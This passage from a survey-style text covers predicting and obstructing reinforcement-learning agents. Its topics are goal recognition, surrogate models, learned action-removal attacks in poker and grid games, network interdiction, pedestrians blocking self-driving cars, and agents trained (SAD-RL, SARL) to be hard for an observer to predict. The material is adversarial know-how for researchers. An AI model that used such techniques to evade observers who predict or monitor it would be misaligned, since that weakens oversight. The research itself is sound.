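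A blocker that allows blends of types would avoid this mistake, since an equal mixture of A and B goes right 60 percent of the time. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) offers such a method for opponents that a library of known strategies can represent, and another that reconstructs the whole strategy when no suitable library exists. It leaves adaptive opponents to future work. The list of types does not always need an exact match, however. Albrecht and Stone report grid pursuit experiments in which type-based planning worked well as long as the list contained a type close enough to the real behaviour.

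Acting as if the most likely type were certain can also be dangerous. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated a self-driving car that had to decide whether a person crossing the road was on foot or on a Segway. A controller that acted on the most probable answer failed in 11 percent of 1,000 trials. One that planned for how its beliefs might change did not fail when people behaved within the assumed limits, and failed in 3.3 percent of trials when they exceeded those limits.

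### Inferring the goal

If an agent moves efficiently, its path gives away its destination. Goal recognition compares the path so far with the cheapest way to each possible goal. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes a simple version that needs only the agent's starting point s and its latest position n:

P(g | s, n) = α · P(g) · exp(−βΔ), where Δ = c(n, g) − c(s, g)

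Here g is a possible goal, P(g) is the probability the observer assigned to g beforehand, and c is the cost of the lowest-cost path between two points. Δ is negative if the agent has come closer to g and positive if it has moved away. α makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β expresses how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. This exponential form is called a Boltzmann distribution. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) also describes an earlier method by Ramírez and Geffner, which compares the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan that leaves out at least one of them.

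Suppose an agent starts at (1, 1) on an open grid. It may be heading for A at (9, 1), B at (1, 9) or C at (9, 9), which the observer considers equally likely. It goes right three times and then up once. With β = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Goal | Δ after three moves right | Probability | Δ after one move up | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 1) | −3 | 48.8% | −2 | 25.9% |
| B (1, 9) | +3 | 2.4% | +2 | 3.5% |
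| C (9, 9) | −3 | 48.8% | −4 | 70.5% |

The first three moves nearly rule out B but don't help the observer distinguish A from C, because going right is equally good for both. The fourth move, up, favors C. With β = 2, the observer would be 98 percent sure of C after the same four moves, since it would expect an agent heading for A to waste almost no moves. With β = 0, it would ignore the moves.

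The prediction also depends on the prior, P(g). *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) assumes that agents prefer nearby goals and makes P(g) proportional to one over the distance to the goal. In the example, C is twice as far from the start as A or B, so its prior falls to 20 percent and its final probability to about 54 percent.

An observer can turn a belief about goals into a prediction of the next move. After the three moves right, an agent heading for A will go right again. If an agent heading for C is equally likely to go right or up, the total probability that the agent goes right is about 73 percent. The observer can make this prediction without having seen the agent on that square before, which a surrogate that only counts moves cannot do. But the method works only if the observer has a list of possible goals and the agent takes reasonably short paths.

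An opponent can defeat an agent by learning its goal, without predicting each move. In *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018), an adversary watches an agent move across a grid and tries to identify which of three tiles is its goal. If the adversary has identified the right tile when the agent arrives, the agent gets a penalty instead of its reward. If the agent follows its ordinary optimal policy, even an adversary with a simple learning rule eventually identifies the goal with probability 1.

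An observer can also act to make an agent reveal more about its goal. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) steers the interaction towards points where a person's choice reveals the most about their goal. In the grid example, a blocker could try to tell A from C by blocking the way right and seeing whether the agent returned to the bottom row after its detour.

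#### Learning to predict destinations

A program can also learn to recognize goals from examples. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) had two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid where each could see only its surroundings. After each training episode, their program worked backwards through the record and labelled every step with the place where the opponent next found food. A transformer, a neural network for sequences, learned to predict these labels from what the agent had seen. Its output was a map of probabilities over the grid, which was fed to the agent's Q-network as an extra input.

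In preliminary runs that started both networks from scratch, the predictor's early maps were little better than noise, and the Q-network learned to ignore them and did not recover. Petran and Edelkamp therefore trained the predictor on recorded games first, then continued to update it during play.

To test whether the agent used the predictions, the researchers replaced the prediction map with zeros after training. On the game map with scattered food and the shortest range of vision, in the runs where ordinary training also worked, the agent's average fell from 3.33 items per game to 2.23. A similar agent trained without any predictor averaged about 2.7. The drop probably overstates the value of the predictions, because the network had never received an all-zero map before. The predictions gave almost no benefit against an opponent that followed the agent around, since its destination depends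 on the agent itself. With only three training runs per setting, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### Predicting several moves ahead

A blocker that needs time to build an obstacle has to predict further ahead than the agent's next move. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues tested how well an observer could do this without knowing the agent's parameters or training method, or having access to its training environment. They recorded 500 episodes of trained agents playing Cartpole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart, and the Atari games Space Invaders and Pong. The agents had stopped learning and exploring.

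The surrogate was a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network first popular in machine translation. It read the agent's recent observations and actions together with the current observation, and gave either the next action or the next ten. A short search over history lengths of up to 50 steps determined how much of the past it read. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the data and used 90 percent for training and 10 percent for testing. For agents trained as deep Q-networks, the accuracy was:

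| Game | Next action | Next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

Accuracy falls by ten points in Cartpole, four in Space Invaders and not at all in Pong when the model predicts the next ten actions instead of just the next one. The ten-action figures are almost certainly the share of individual actions predicted correctly, not the share of sequences predicted without a mistake. If errors were independent, a model that got 83 percent of single actions right would get all ten right about 16 percent of the time. In the Atari games, the search also selected different history lengths for the two tasks, so they differ in more than how far ahead the model predicts.

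These figures are high for an observer with so little access, but two gaps in the paper limit what we can conclude from them about blocking. The paper does not make clear whether the shuffling kept whole episodes together, and it does not report how often a trivial guess would have been right. In Cartpole, the player has only two actions and needs both about equally often to keep the pole up, so always guessing the more common one would probably score not much above 50 percent. The equivalent score for the Atari games is hard to estimate.

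Zhao and colleagues used the surrogate to compute small changes to the agent's input, intended to make it act wrongly, rather than to place obstacles. These changes lowered the agents' scores no more than random noise of the same size did. The attacks also weakened after they began, which the researchers attribute to the surrogate's poor predictions in states it had never observed. Accurate prediction therefore did not guarantee an effective attack, though placing an obstacle in a predicted path uses the prediction more directly than altering pixels does.

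### Feeding predictions to an adversary

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, made prediction part of a learning adversary. Their experiments used simulated contests between jointed bodies, such as sumo wrestling and You Shall Not Pass, in which one player tries to get past the other. The victim's policy was fixed. Training repeated the following steps:

1. The adversary plays the victim, and the program records what the victim does.
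2. A discriminator network learns to tell the victim's behaviour from that of an imitator.
3. The imitator learns to fool the discriminator, which makes it behave more like the victim.
4. The imitator predicts the victim's next action in the current state.
5. The adversary receives this prediction along with the state, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to win more often.

An enhanced version also trains the imitator to reduce the adversary's reward, so that the adversary practises with forecasts of a somewhat stronger victim.

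Bui and colleagues then hid the victim from the trained adversary by setting the part of the adversary's observation that showed the victim to zero. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games that each adversary won in two of the contests.

| Adversary | You Shall Not Pass, normal | You Shall Not Pass, blinded | Sumo Humans, normal | Sumo Humans, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opponent | 38 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
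| Earlier method ADRL | 56 | 48 | 22 | 0 |
| Earlier method APL | 68 | 65 | 36 | 1 |
| With imitator | 58 | 62 | 73 | 69 |
| With enhanced imitator | 67 | 68 | 72 | 66 |

The results in Sumo Humans support the imitator most clearly. Without a view of the victim, the two earlier methods, APL and ADRL, hardly ever won, while the win rates of adversaries with an imitator fell only a few points. In You Shall Not Pass, the earlier methods also kept most of their wins, so seeing the victim evidently made little difference there. Even in Sumo Humans, the gap is much smaller if ties count as successes. The blinded adversaries with an imitator then succeeded in 80 to 83 percent of games, compared with 62 percent for APL and 83 percent for ADRL.

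The other two contests add little evidence. In Sumo Ants, the adversaries with an imitator won only 2 or 3 percent of games, whether or not they could see the victim. In Kick and Defend, the published results are identical before and after blinding for all five adversaries, including the original opponent, which may be a copying error.

The blinded adversary still had indirect information about the victim, because the imitator received the full state, including the victim's position, and gave the adversary a prediction based on it. The test therefore supports the claim that a predicted action can replace a direct view of the victim, but it does not show that an adversary can do without observations of the victim altogether.

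Because the adversary changes as it learns, the victim keeps encountering new situations and the imitator's data keep shifting. Bui and colleagues prove that an imitator trained against one version of the adversary remains nearly as good against another if the two versions behave similarly. Their bound on how much worse the imitator can get grows with the square root of the difference between the two versions. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 10,000 when γ = 0.99, so the bound may be too loose to be useful when the adversary changes substantially.

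### Blockers without a surrogate

A blocker can also learn by trial and error which positions or obstacles make the agent fail, much as Kujur's adversary learned which actions to delete. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier adversaries of this kind as treating the target agent like any other part of the environment. Anything such a blocker learns about the agent's habits is contained in its own policy, so researchers call this implicit modelling.

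Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, compared a learning adversary with two patrolling ones on a six-by-six grid. A Q-learning agent had to travel from the upper left corner to the lower right, and a collision with the adversary ended the episode. One patrolling adversary covered three cells near the goal and the other covered five. The learning adversary also used Q-learning and received a reward of 100 for each collision. After 2,000 episodes, it collided with the agent in 86 percent of episodes, compared with 40 percent for the three-cell patrol and 20 percent for the five-cell patrol.

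These figures are for agents that could not see the cells around them. When the agent could see its neighbouring cells, the rates fell to about 41 percent for the learning adversary, 7 percent for the three-cell patrol and zero for the five-cell patrol. Seeing those cells almost removed the danger from the fixed patrols but only halved it for the learning adversary. According to the paper, this adversary learns to predict the agent's moves, but it has no separate predictor to test for accuracy. It also started in the same corner as the agent, while the patrols stayed near the goal, so part of its advantage may come from its position.

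Explicit and implicit modelling need different data. An explicit surrogate can learn from every step it observes, even before the blocker interferes, because the agent's actual action provides the correct answer. The blocker can also reuse the surrogate with a new kind of obstacle. An implicit blocker learns mainly from its successes and failures, which may be rare at first, but it never has to identify the agent's actions, and it is trained to make the agent fail rather than to predict accurately. It may have trouble with an agent it did not encounter in training. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that implicitly trained policies have no explicit mechanism for adapting to new opponents once training ends.

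La Gatta and colleagues tested their pursuer with and without its position predictor. Against an evader that had no predictor, the pursuer won 62 percent of games with the predictor and 47.2 percent without it. The predictor also reduced how often the pursuer requested the evader's position, from 24 percent of steps to 15 percent. The pursuer could not see the evader between requests, so a blocker that can always see the agent might gain less from prediction.

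### What an accuracy figure is worth

Suppose an agent moves right 60 percent of the time. An observer that always predicts a move to the right is correct 60 percent of the time without learning when the agent does something else. A surrogate with 75 percent accuracy reduces the error rate only from 40 percent to 25 percent. If the agent moved in all four directions equally often, 75 percent accuracy would be a much larger improvement, because always predicting the same direction would be correct only 25 percent of the time.

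Guessing that the agent will repeat its last move is often a harder baseline to beat than guessing its most common move. If an agent crosses the grid by going right nine times and then up nine times, guessing the same direction every time is correct for only 50 percent of its moves. Guessing that it will repeat its last move is correct for 16 of the 17 moves after the first, and fails only at the turn.

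A correct guess lets the blocker obstruct the agent, even if the guess was easy. Comparing the blocker with baselines shows how much of its success depends on the surrogate. If a blocker that always closes the square straight ahead does equally well, the agent is still vulnerable to blocking, but learning to predict its actions adds nothing.

Accuracy should also be measured separately where the agent has a real choice. An agent might spend 80 percent of its steps in corridors, where only one move makes sense, and 20 percent at junctions with two good options. A surrogate that is right 99 percent of the time in the corridors and 50 percent at the junctions would have an overall accuracy of 89 percent. Most of that accuracy would come from the corridors, where the blocker hardly needs a surrogate, while its predictions at the junctions would be no better than chance.

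Low accuracy can also understate how much a predictive model has learned about an agent. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) fitted 100 decision trees to the behaviour of Atari agents and measured how accurately the trees predicted actions in unseen episodes. It then altered game states in the ways that most changed the trees' predictions, and checked whether the agents changed their actions too. The trees and agents still agreed strongly in complex games where accuracy was lower, which suggests that the trees had found many of the features that drove the agents' choices.

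Finally, accuracy measured on undisturbed behaviour may fall once obstacles push the agent onto unfamiliar squares. If a surrogate is right 95 percent of the time on the agent's usual routes and 60 percent of the time on detours, and detours grow to 40 percent of the steps, its overall accuracy falls to 81 percent. Refitting on the new data can recover some of this loss, but it may not help much against agents like those of Shymanski and colleagues, which train to mislead a surrogate. Accuracy is therefore best measured while the blocker is active, on moves the surrogate predicted before observing them.

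## Where and when a block does the most damage

The harm a block does depends on what the agent can still do once the obstacle is there, and on whether the blocker knew early enough where to put it. Even a correct prediction can help a blocker very little. If an agent on open ground needs to go both right and up, an obstacle on its right does not delay it as long as the agent can see it, because the agent can go up first. An obstacle in the only doorway in a wall, however, can end the trip.

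### Forms of obstruction

| Form | What the blocker has to predict | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Occupying the next square | The agent's next action | One step, or more if the blocker has to travel there |
| Placing a lasting obstacle | A square the agent will need at some point | Any time before the agent gets there |
| Removing an action | Which action the agent needs in a given state | Before the agent chooses |
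| Cutting a route | Which route the agent will take | Often before the trip starts |
| Waiting at the destination | The agent's goal | Long enough to get there first |

A blocker that needs several moves to get into position has to predict further ahead, which usually makes mistakes more likely. But where the agent will be later can be easier to predict than its next move. If every path to the goal goes through one doorway, the blocker knows the agent will come there, even if it can't predict any of the moves along the way. Once the blocker has worked out the goal, it also knows the agent will head there.

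To remove an action, an adversary needs control over the agent's options, for example through the software or machinery the agent runs on. Kujur mentions failed actuators and withdrawn software interfaces as ordinary ways for an agent to lose a capability. Deleting "up" from the agent's options on one grid square has the same effect as a visible wall above that square.

### The damage of one block

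The average damage of a single block is roughly a product of three numbers:

damage = (chance that the agent reaches the state) × (chance that the prediction is right) × (value gap)

The value gap in a state is how much worse off the agent is when it loses its best action there. It equals the Q-value of the best action minus the Q-value of the next-best action. On a grid, counting the extra moves caused by the block is often simpler.

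Suppose a blocker can place one obstacle per trip, either at a square on open ground or at a doorway in a long wall. From the open square, the agent usually heads straight for a goal in the same row, and going around an obstacle takes two extra moves. Going around a blocked doorway takes 12. The agent comes to the doorway less often, and the surrogate predicts its behaviour there much less accurately. A wrong prediction adds no moves to the agent's trip in either place.

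| Place | Agent gets there | Prediction is right | Extra moves | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 90% | 95% | 2 | 1.71 moves |
| Doorway | 50% | 60% | 12 | 3.60 moves |

The block at the doorway does about twice as much damage, even though the prediction there is far less accurate. It remains the better choice until accuracy there falls below 28.5 percent. An opponent could not learn this from the surrogate's overall accuracy.

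When the agent has a deadline, the damage also depends on how much time is left. Suppose the agent is 10 moves from its goal and an obstacle adds 12 more. With 30 steps left, the agent still reaches the goal in time, but with 20 left, it fails. If only success counts, the value gap of the same obstacle in the same place is zero in the first case and the full value of success in the second.

Several blocks together can do more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects. In a room with two equally good doors, closing either one does the agent no harm, but closing both traps it. A second obstacle on a route the agent has already given up does no further harm. Kujur notes that finding the best set of states to attack is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. A practical shortcut is to multiply each state's value gap by the chance that the agent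 reaches that state, then attack the states with the highest results.

### Learning which actions to remove

Kujur's adversary must leave the victim at least one legal action and usually deletes only one at a time. Its budget, k, is the number of different situations in which it may interfere. The victim sees only the remaining actions and doesn't know the adversary exists.

The training has two levels:

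1. In the inner level, the victim trains for 500 episodes with the deletions in force, and learns to play as well as it can with what is left.
2. In the outer level, the adversary adjusts its deletions once, using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Deletions that came before low scores for the victim become more likely.

These two levels alternate for 20 to 25 rounds. The adversary trains on all situations, and the program then enforces a budget by applying only the k deletions the adversary is most confident about. In the main experiments, the victim and its opponent both keep learning through self-play, in which an algorithm plays against itself, and the deletions affect only the victim.

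Kujur's theory uses the same product as above without the accuracy term, because the adversary deletes an action and does not have to guess whether the victim would have taken it. If the deletion leaves only one action, the loss is the chance of reaching the situation times the difference in Q-value between the victim's best action and the forced one. Kujur states this as a lower bound, and it is exact if both players play as before in every other situation. The victim can lose less if it learns to avoid the situation, or more if the opponent learns to exploit the forced move.

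#### Results in poker

The largest experiments used Leduc poker with decks of different sizes and a DQN as the victim. The table gives the victim's average score per hand.

| Cards in the deck | Situations the victim can face | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 10 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 20 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
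| 40 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

In the largest game, the victim scored −3.00 under learned removal, about 4.8 times its −0.63 under random removal. In the smallest game, the ratio was 2.2. Kujur concludes that the adversary's advantage grows with the size of the game, but nearly all of the growth comes between the six-card and ten-card decks, mainly because random removal became less harmful.

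Kujur compared learned removal with random removal in the same number of situations, using a Q-learning victim and the six-card deck. The victim scored −2.32 under learned removal and −1.03 under random removal, so the damage depends greatly on which deletions are made, not just on how many situations they affect.

The choice of where to interfere matters most when the adversary has a small budget. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game where the victim can face only six situations, the victim scored −0.02 without interference. When the adversary could interfere in only one situation (k = 1), learned removal lowered the score to −0.21, while random removal made no difference. With k = 6, the adversary interfered everywhere, and the two methods produced similar scores, −0.98 and −0.92. At k = 4, random removal did more harm than learned removal, with scores of −0.41 and −0.28, so a learned adversary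 can underestimate the worst damage possible.

Kujur also tested the shortcut of ranking situations by reach times value gap. In Kuhn poker with k = 3, an adversary that deleted the victim's best action in the three top-ranked situations held the victim to −0.29, compared with −0.22 for the learned adversary and −0.19 for random removal. This is what the formula predicts, but the margins of error overlap. A comparison across budgets also gives the value gap only modest support. The victim's score correlated at 0.77 with the chance of reaching situations where it still had a choice, and at 0.81 when those situations were weighted by their value gaps.

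#### Results in a pursuit grid

In a five-by-five grid, the victim tried to reach a goal while a predator tried to intercept it. Each could go up, down, left or right, or stay put. The victim's average rewards were:

| Removal | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | +0.70 |
| Always "up" | +0.71 |
| Random, each action with probability 0.3 | +0.04 |
| Learned | −0.58 |

Always deleting "up" did nothing because the victim found another way. The learned adversary instead chose which action to delete based on what the victim needed in each position.

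In another grid game, where two agents competed to collect four resources, learned removal lowered the victim's score by 0.13 and random removal lowered it by 0.10. Always removing "up" raised the score by 0.32. Kujur attributes the small gap between learned and random removal to the game having many states of about equal value, so an adversary gains little from choosing its targets carefully.

#### Harm without prediction

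Kujur's adversary learns which actions matter rather than which one comes next, so it also works on victims that choose at random. In six-card Leduc poker, the score fell from −0.08 to −3.32 for a victim trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method that learns a stochastic policy. It fell less, from −0.01 to −1.58, for a victim trained with neural fictitious self-play, which averages its strategies over time.

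The adversary also did not need to study each victim separately. In Kuhn poker, newly trained victims scored −1.03 under deletions learned against one victim and −0.87 under deletions learned for each of them. This suggests that the weak points come largely from the game rather than from a particular player's habits.

In the pursuit grid, as in the one-step game with a visible block, the victim loses because its remaining options are worse. Surprise does not explain the losses, since the players take turns, both can see the whole board, and the victim chooses only from the actions that are still available. Hiding its intentions would not restore the blocked action.

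In six-card Leduc poker, Q-learning victims did worse when they trained under the deletions. A victim that first faced the deletions after training scored −0.58, one that continued training under them scored −2.65, and one that trained under them from scratch scored −2.71. This is probably because the opponent was also training and learned to exploit the victim's restricted play. But that may not fully explain the result, because in Kuhn poker the victim did almost as badly against an opponent that had stopped learning (−0.84, with a wide margin of error) as against one that kept learning (−0.98).

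### Cutting a route in secret

A blocker with time to prepare can close part of a route before the agent sets out. Researchers call this network interdiction. Washburn and Wood's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (1995) analysed a basic version, in which an evader travels from one point of a network to another while an interdictor inspects one of the links. The interdictor represented U.S. and allied forces trying to stop drug shipments along the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean.

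Each player has to choose a mixed strategy. Washburn and Wood showed that standard methods for calculating flows through a network give both players' optimal strategies without listing every route in a payoff table. Such a table can be very large because the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

In the simplest case, the agent fails whenever its route includes the closed link. *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) restates the solution in terms of k, the largest number of routes from start to destination that share no link.

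- The agent picks one of these k routes at random, with equal probability. Any given link is on at most one of them, so whichever link the blocker closes, it stops the agent with probability at most 1/k.
- The blocker finds a minimum cut, which is the smallest set of links whose closure would separate the start from the destination. By a classic result called Menger's theorem, this set also has k links. The blocker closes one of them at random. Every route uses at least one link in the cut, so the blocker stops the agent with probability at least 1/k, whatever route it takes.

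Neither player can improve on 1/k if the other plays this way. The blocker can achieve 1/k with only a map, without knowing the agent's habits. A surrogate is useful when the agent is predictable. If the agent always takes the same route and the blocker knows it, the blocker succeeds every time.

A corner of a grid has only two links to the rest of the grid, so an agent that starts there cannot reduce its chance of being stopped below one half, however it mixes its routes. On a ten-by-ten grid there are 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners, but they all begin with one of the same two moves. The agent can achieve one half by choosing at random, with equal probability, between the two routes that follow the edges. Both take 18 moves, so mixing them does not make the trip longer. If the start and the goal are both away from the edges, four separate routes exist and the limit falls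 to one quarter, though some of the four will be longer than the shortest route.

A blocker that can close two links can trap the agent in the corner by closing both exits. In general, if an agent picks uniformly at random among k separate routes, a blocker that can secretly close c links, where c is at most k, stops it with probability at most c/k.

In the original game, an inspection may fail to detect the evader, and the chance of detection can differ from link to link. Suppose an evader can travel by road, where an inspection always detects it, or by river, where an inspection detects it half the time. If it takes the river two thirds of the time, its chance of detection is one third whichever route the interdictor inspects. The evader uses the road less often because it is more dangerous, but still uses it sometimes, because otherwise the interdictor would always inspect the river.

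#### Ambushes on squares

Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2016), in *Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games*, study an adversary that sets an ambush at a point rather than on a link, which is closer to placing an obstacle on a grid square. If an ambush does equal harm at every point, the chance of being caught under optimal play is 1/κ, where κ is the largest number of routes that share no point except the start and the destination.

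In one of their examples, the traveller has three ways to leave the start but must pass through one of two points just before the destination. The ambusher ignores the three early points and picks each of the last two with equal probability, so the traveller's chance of being caught is one half. If some ambushes would cause a greater loss than others, the traveller should minimise the largest product of the chance of passing a point and the loss from an ambush there. This is the damage formula with the loss from an ambush in place of the value gap.

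Boidot and colleagues extend the game to open terrain, where its value depends on the width of the narrowest passage relative to the ambusher's reach. They mention protecting cash transports and ships threatened by pirates as applications of this line of work.

In these games, both players fix their plans before the trip. An agent that can turn around at a closed link loses time instead of failing outright. A blocker that watches the trip can wait before deciding where to act. Bochkarev and Smith (2024), in *Monte Carlo tree search for dynamic shortest-path interdiction*, study a version in which the players take turns, with the blocker choosing links to attack and the agent choosing a link to travel along.

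An agent that can see which ways are closed before it moves may not need to randomise, as in Littman's games with alternating turns. *Two-person Positive Shortest Path Games Have Nash Equilibria in Pure Stationary Strategies* (2024) covers a game in which a blocker can close all but one of the exits at some junctions, while the agent chooses freely at the others. If every move has a positive cost, the game has an equilibrium in which both players use deterministic policies.

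### When everyone knows the rule

Sometimes a blocker does not need a learned model, because the agent follows a rule that everyone knows. For example, a driverless car stops for people in the road, so anyone can hold it up by standing in front of it.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. According to Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a pedestrian at a crosswalk usually gives way to a human driver, even when the pedestrian has the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian has far more to lose. A self-driving car is neither drunk nor distracted, and it obeys the law, so the pedestrian can make it stop by stepping out, as long as it has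 enough distance to brake.

The pedestrian's decision comes down to a simple comparison. Let g be the benefit of crossing first, L the loss from being hit, and h the probability that the car does not stop. Stepping out pays if

(1 − h)g > hL

If L is 100,000 times as large as g, this holds only when h is below about 1 in 100,000. A pedestrian may not trust a human driver that much, but could come to trust a self-driving car that much.

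Randomising would not be an acceptable defence here, because to deter pedestrians the car would sometimes have to keep going when someone was in its way. A collision is terrible for both sides, so this is not a zero-sum game, and the car's predictability is part of what makes it safe. Millard-Ball instead discusses changes to the street. Cities could put up fences, remove crosswalks and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could give pedestrians more of the street and move drop-offs to the edges of busy districts.

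The analysis is a thought experiment about cities full of self-driving cars rather than a study of how people behave around them. In UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, Millard-Ball said he had never tried stepping in front of a self-driving car because he always noticed them too late.

People have already obstructed autonomous machines in real life. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a retired professor who blocked a robot to protest against the delivery fleet in her neighbourhood. She was willing to risk arrest, which suggests the law may deter such blocking more than anything the robot can do.

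A car that cannot drive away can also put its passengers at risk. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, Barmann (2026) describes how vandals attacked a Waymo robotaxi, leaving a passenger helpless and in grave danger.

Police have also blocked a driverless car's path. On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while a crew cleared debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the car eventually returned to its place in the stopped traffic. The officers did not need a record of the car's past behaviour, because they could already tell from its slow movement where it was trying to go.

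## Grid-world experiments with a blocker that learns the agent's policy

Two 2026 studies by Joe Shymanski of the University of Tulsa and co-authors combine surrogates and obstacles on a grid. One used a method called SAD-RL to train agents to be hard to predict. In the other, Shymanski and Sen extended the method under the name SARL and tested the trained agents against a blocker that learned their policies during the test.

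### Training an agent to be hard to predict

Researchers sometimes explain a neural network's decisions by fitting a decision tree to them, because people can read a tree. SAD-RL treats the tree as a stand-in for an opponent and penalises the agent when the tree predicts it well. Each training episode has four steps:

1. The agent plays the episode, and the program records every state and action.
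2. The program divides the record into two parts, fits a surrogate to one part and measures its accuracy on the other.
3. It replaces the reward for the last move with one that falls as surrogate accuracy rises.
4. The agent updates its policy using the changed reward.

The new reward for the last move is

R = [(1 − λ)P + λ(1 − 2A)] × (H − T)

Here P is 1 if the agent reached the goal and −1 if it failed, A is the surrogate accuracy as a fraction, H is the maximum number of steps, and T is the step on which the episode ended. The weight λ sets how much predictability counts compared with the task, from 0 (not at all) to 1. The factor H − T makes quick trips worth more.

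For an agent that reaches the goal, the bracketed term simplifies to 1 − 2λA. If λ is 0.8 and the agent arrives after 20 of its 100 steps, the reward is 0.36 × 80, or 28.8, when the surrogate predicts 40 percent of its moves, and −0.12 × 80, or −9.6, when it predicts 70 percent.

In the grid, a failed episode runs until the time limit, so H − T is zero and the agent earns nothing. If λ is 0.8 and the surrogate predicts more than 62.5 percent of the agent's moves, the agent therefore earns more by running out of time than by reaching its goal. If λ is 0.5 or less, reaching the goal is never worse than failing. Even when λ is 1, the agent earns nothing for being unpredictable unless it reaches the goal.

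#### The first grid

The agent started in the top left corner and had 100 steps to reach a goal at a random place some distance away. At each step, the blocker had a 15 percent chance of trying to place an obstacle. It used the agent's recent moves and most common directions, not the surrogate, so an agent could fool the surrogate without making the obstacles any less effective.

Shymanski and colleagues trained nine deep Q-networks, each with a different λ. The surrogate was a decision tree that applied at most three tests to a state, so it had at most eight leaves. They then sorted the training episodes by whether the agent reached the goal and whether it was hard to predict. Episodes that met both conditions were most common near λ = 0.8. At λ = 1, the agent began to trade some success for lower surrogate accuracy.

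These results come from training, when an epsilon-greedy agent still makes some random moves that no surrogate could predict. The surrogate also had very little data, because the program fitted a new one after each episode. An episode of 20 moves gives only 20 examples, and the program uses some of them to measure accuracy. An opponent that had watched hundreds of episodes might have predicted the same agents much better. With only one agent per weight λ, chance could easily have changed which weight did best.

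#### Sharks and minnows

SAD-RL's other test is a pursuit game in continuous space. A minnow starts at one wall of an arena and tries to reach the opposite wall, while a shark tries to catch it. Neither can turn sharply, and hitting any wall other than the minnow's target is fatal. An episode lasts up to ten simulated minutes, with ten decisions per second. The result P is 1 if the minnow reaches the target wall, 0 if it survives without reaching it, and −1 if it dies. The minnow also gets a reward at each step for being close to the target.

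The surrogate is a regression tree with up to seven levels of tests. It predicts the minnow's action, which consists of two numbers, its speed and its change of heading. An exact match is unlikely, so a prediction counts as correct if both numbers are within 0.5 of the true ones.

The researchers used PPO, the policy-gradient method also used in Kujur's poker experiments, after two other learning methods gave poor results. The minnow first practised against a stationary shark, then a slow one, then one half as fast as the minnow, and finally one equally fast. The researchers then trained four versions of this minnow for more than 5,000 further episodes, with λ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They saved each version at seven stages and tested all 28 saved minnows for 300 episodes each.

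Minnows trained with λ = 0.5 had the best balance between winning and being hard to predict. In the published examples, the ordinary minnow takes a fairly direct route, while the λ = 0.5 minnow briefly moves towards the shark, then weaves gently past it. Minnows trained with a higher λ were harder to predict but won less consistently.

The shark in this game always steers towards the minnow's current position and makes no predictions, so being hard to predict cannot have helped the minnow escape. If the λ = 0.5 minnow did win more often because it lured the shark inwards, it was exploiting the shark's fixed rule.

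#### Is it just noise?

An agent can defeat a surrogate by acting at random. To check whether SAD-RL did more than this, Shymanski and colleagues measured the entropy of the agents' actions, which is higher when an agent spreads its choices more evenly. Among episodes with the same λ, entropy and unpredictability were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.17 in magnitude. Across all episodes, the correlation was about 0.50, but it fell to 0.017 when the researchers controlled for λ.

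The last of these figures is weaker evidence than it seems. If a higher λ makes agents more random and therefore harder to predict, controlling for λ removes the effect in question.

In a separate experiment, the researchers added random noise to an ordinary agent until its average entropy matched that of the λ = 0.5 agent. The surrogate still predicted the noisy agent better than the λ = 0.5 agent. This suggests that SAD-RL agents do something more structured than adding noise. The comparison may favour them, though, because in the continuous game, noise that moves an action by less than 0.5 may not count against the surrogate.

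Structure can also be a weakness, because a larger model may learn a pattern that a small tree misses.

### A blocker that learns during the test

Shymanski and colleagues expected SAD-RL agents to do better than ordinary ones against adaptive opponents, but had not tested this. Shymanski and Sen did so with SARL, which can reward predictability as well as penalise it:

R = (1 − |λ|)P + λ(2A − 1)

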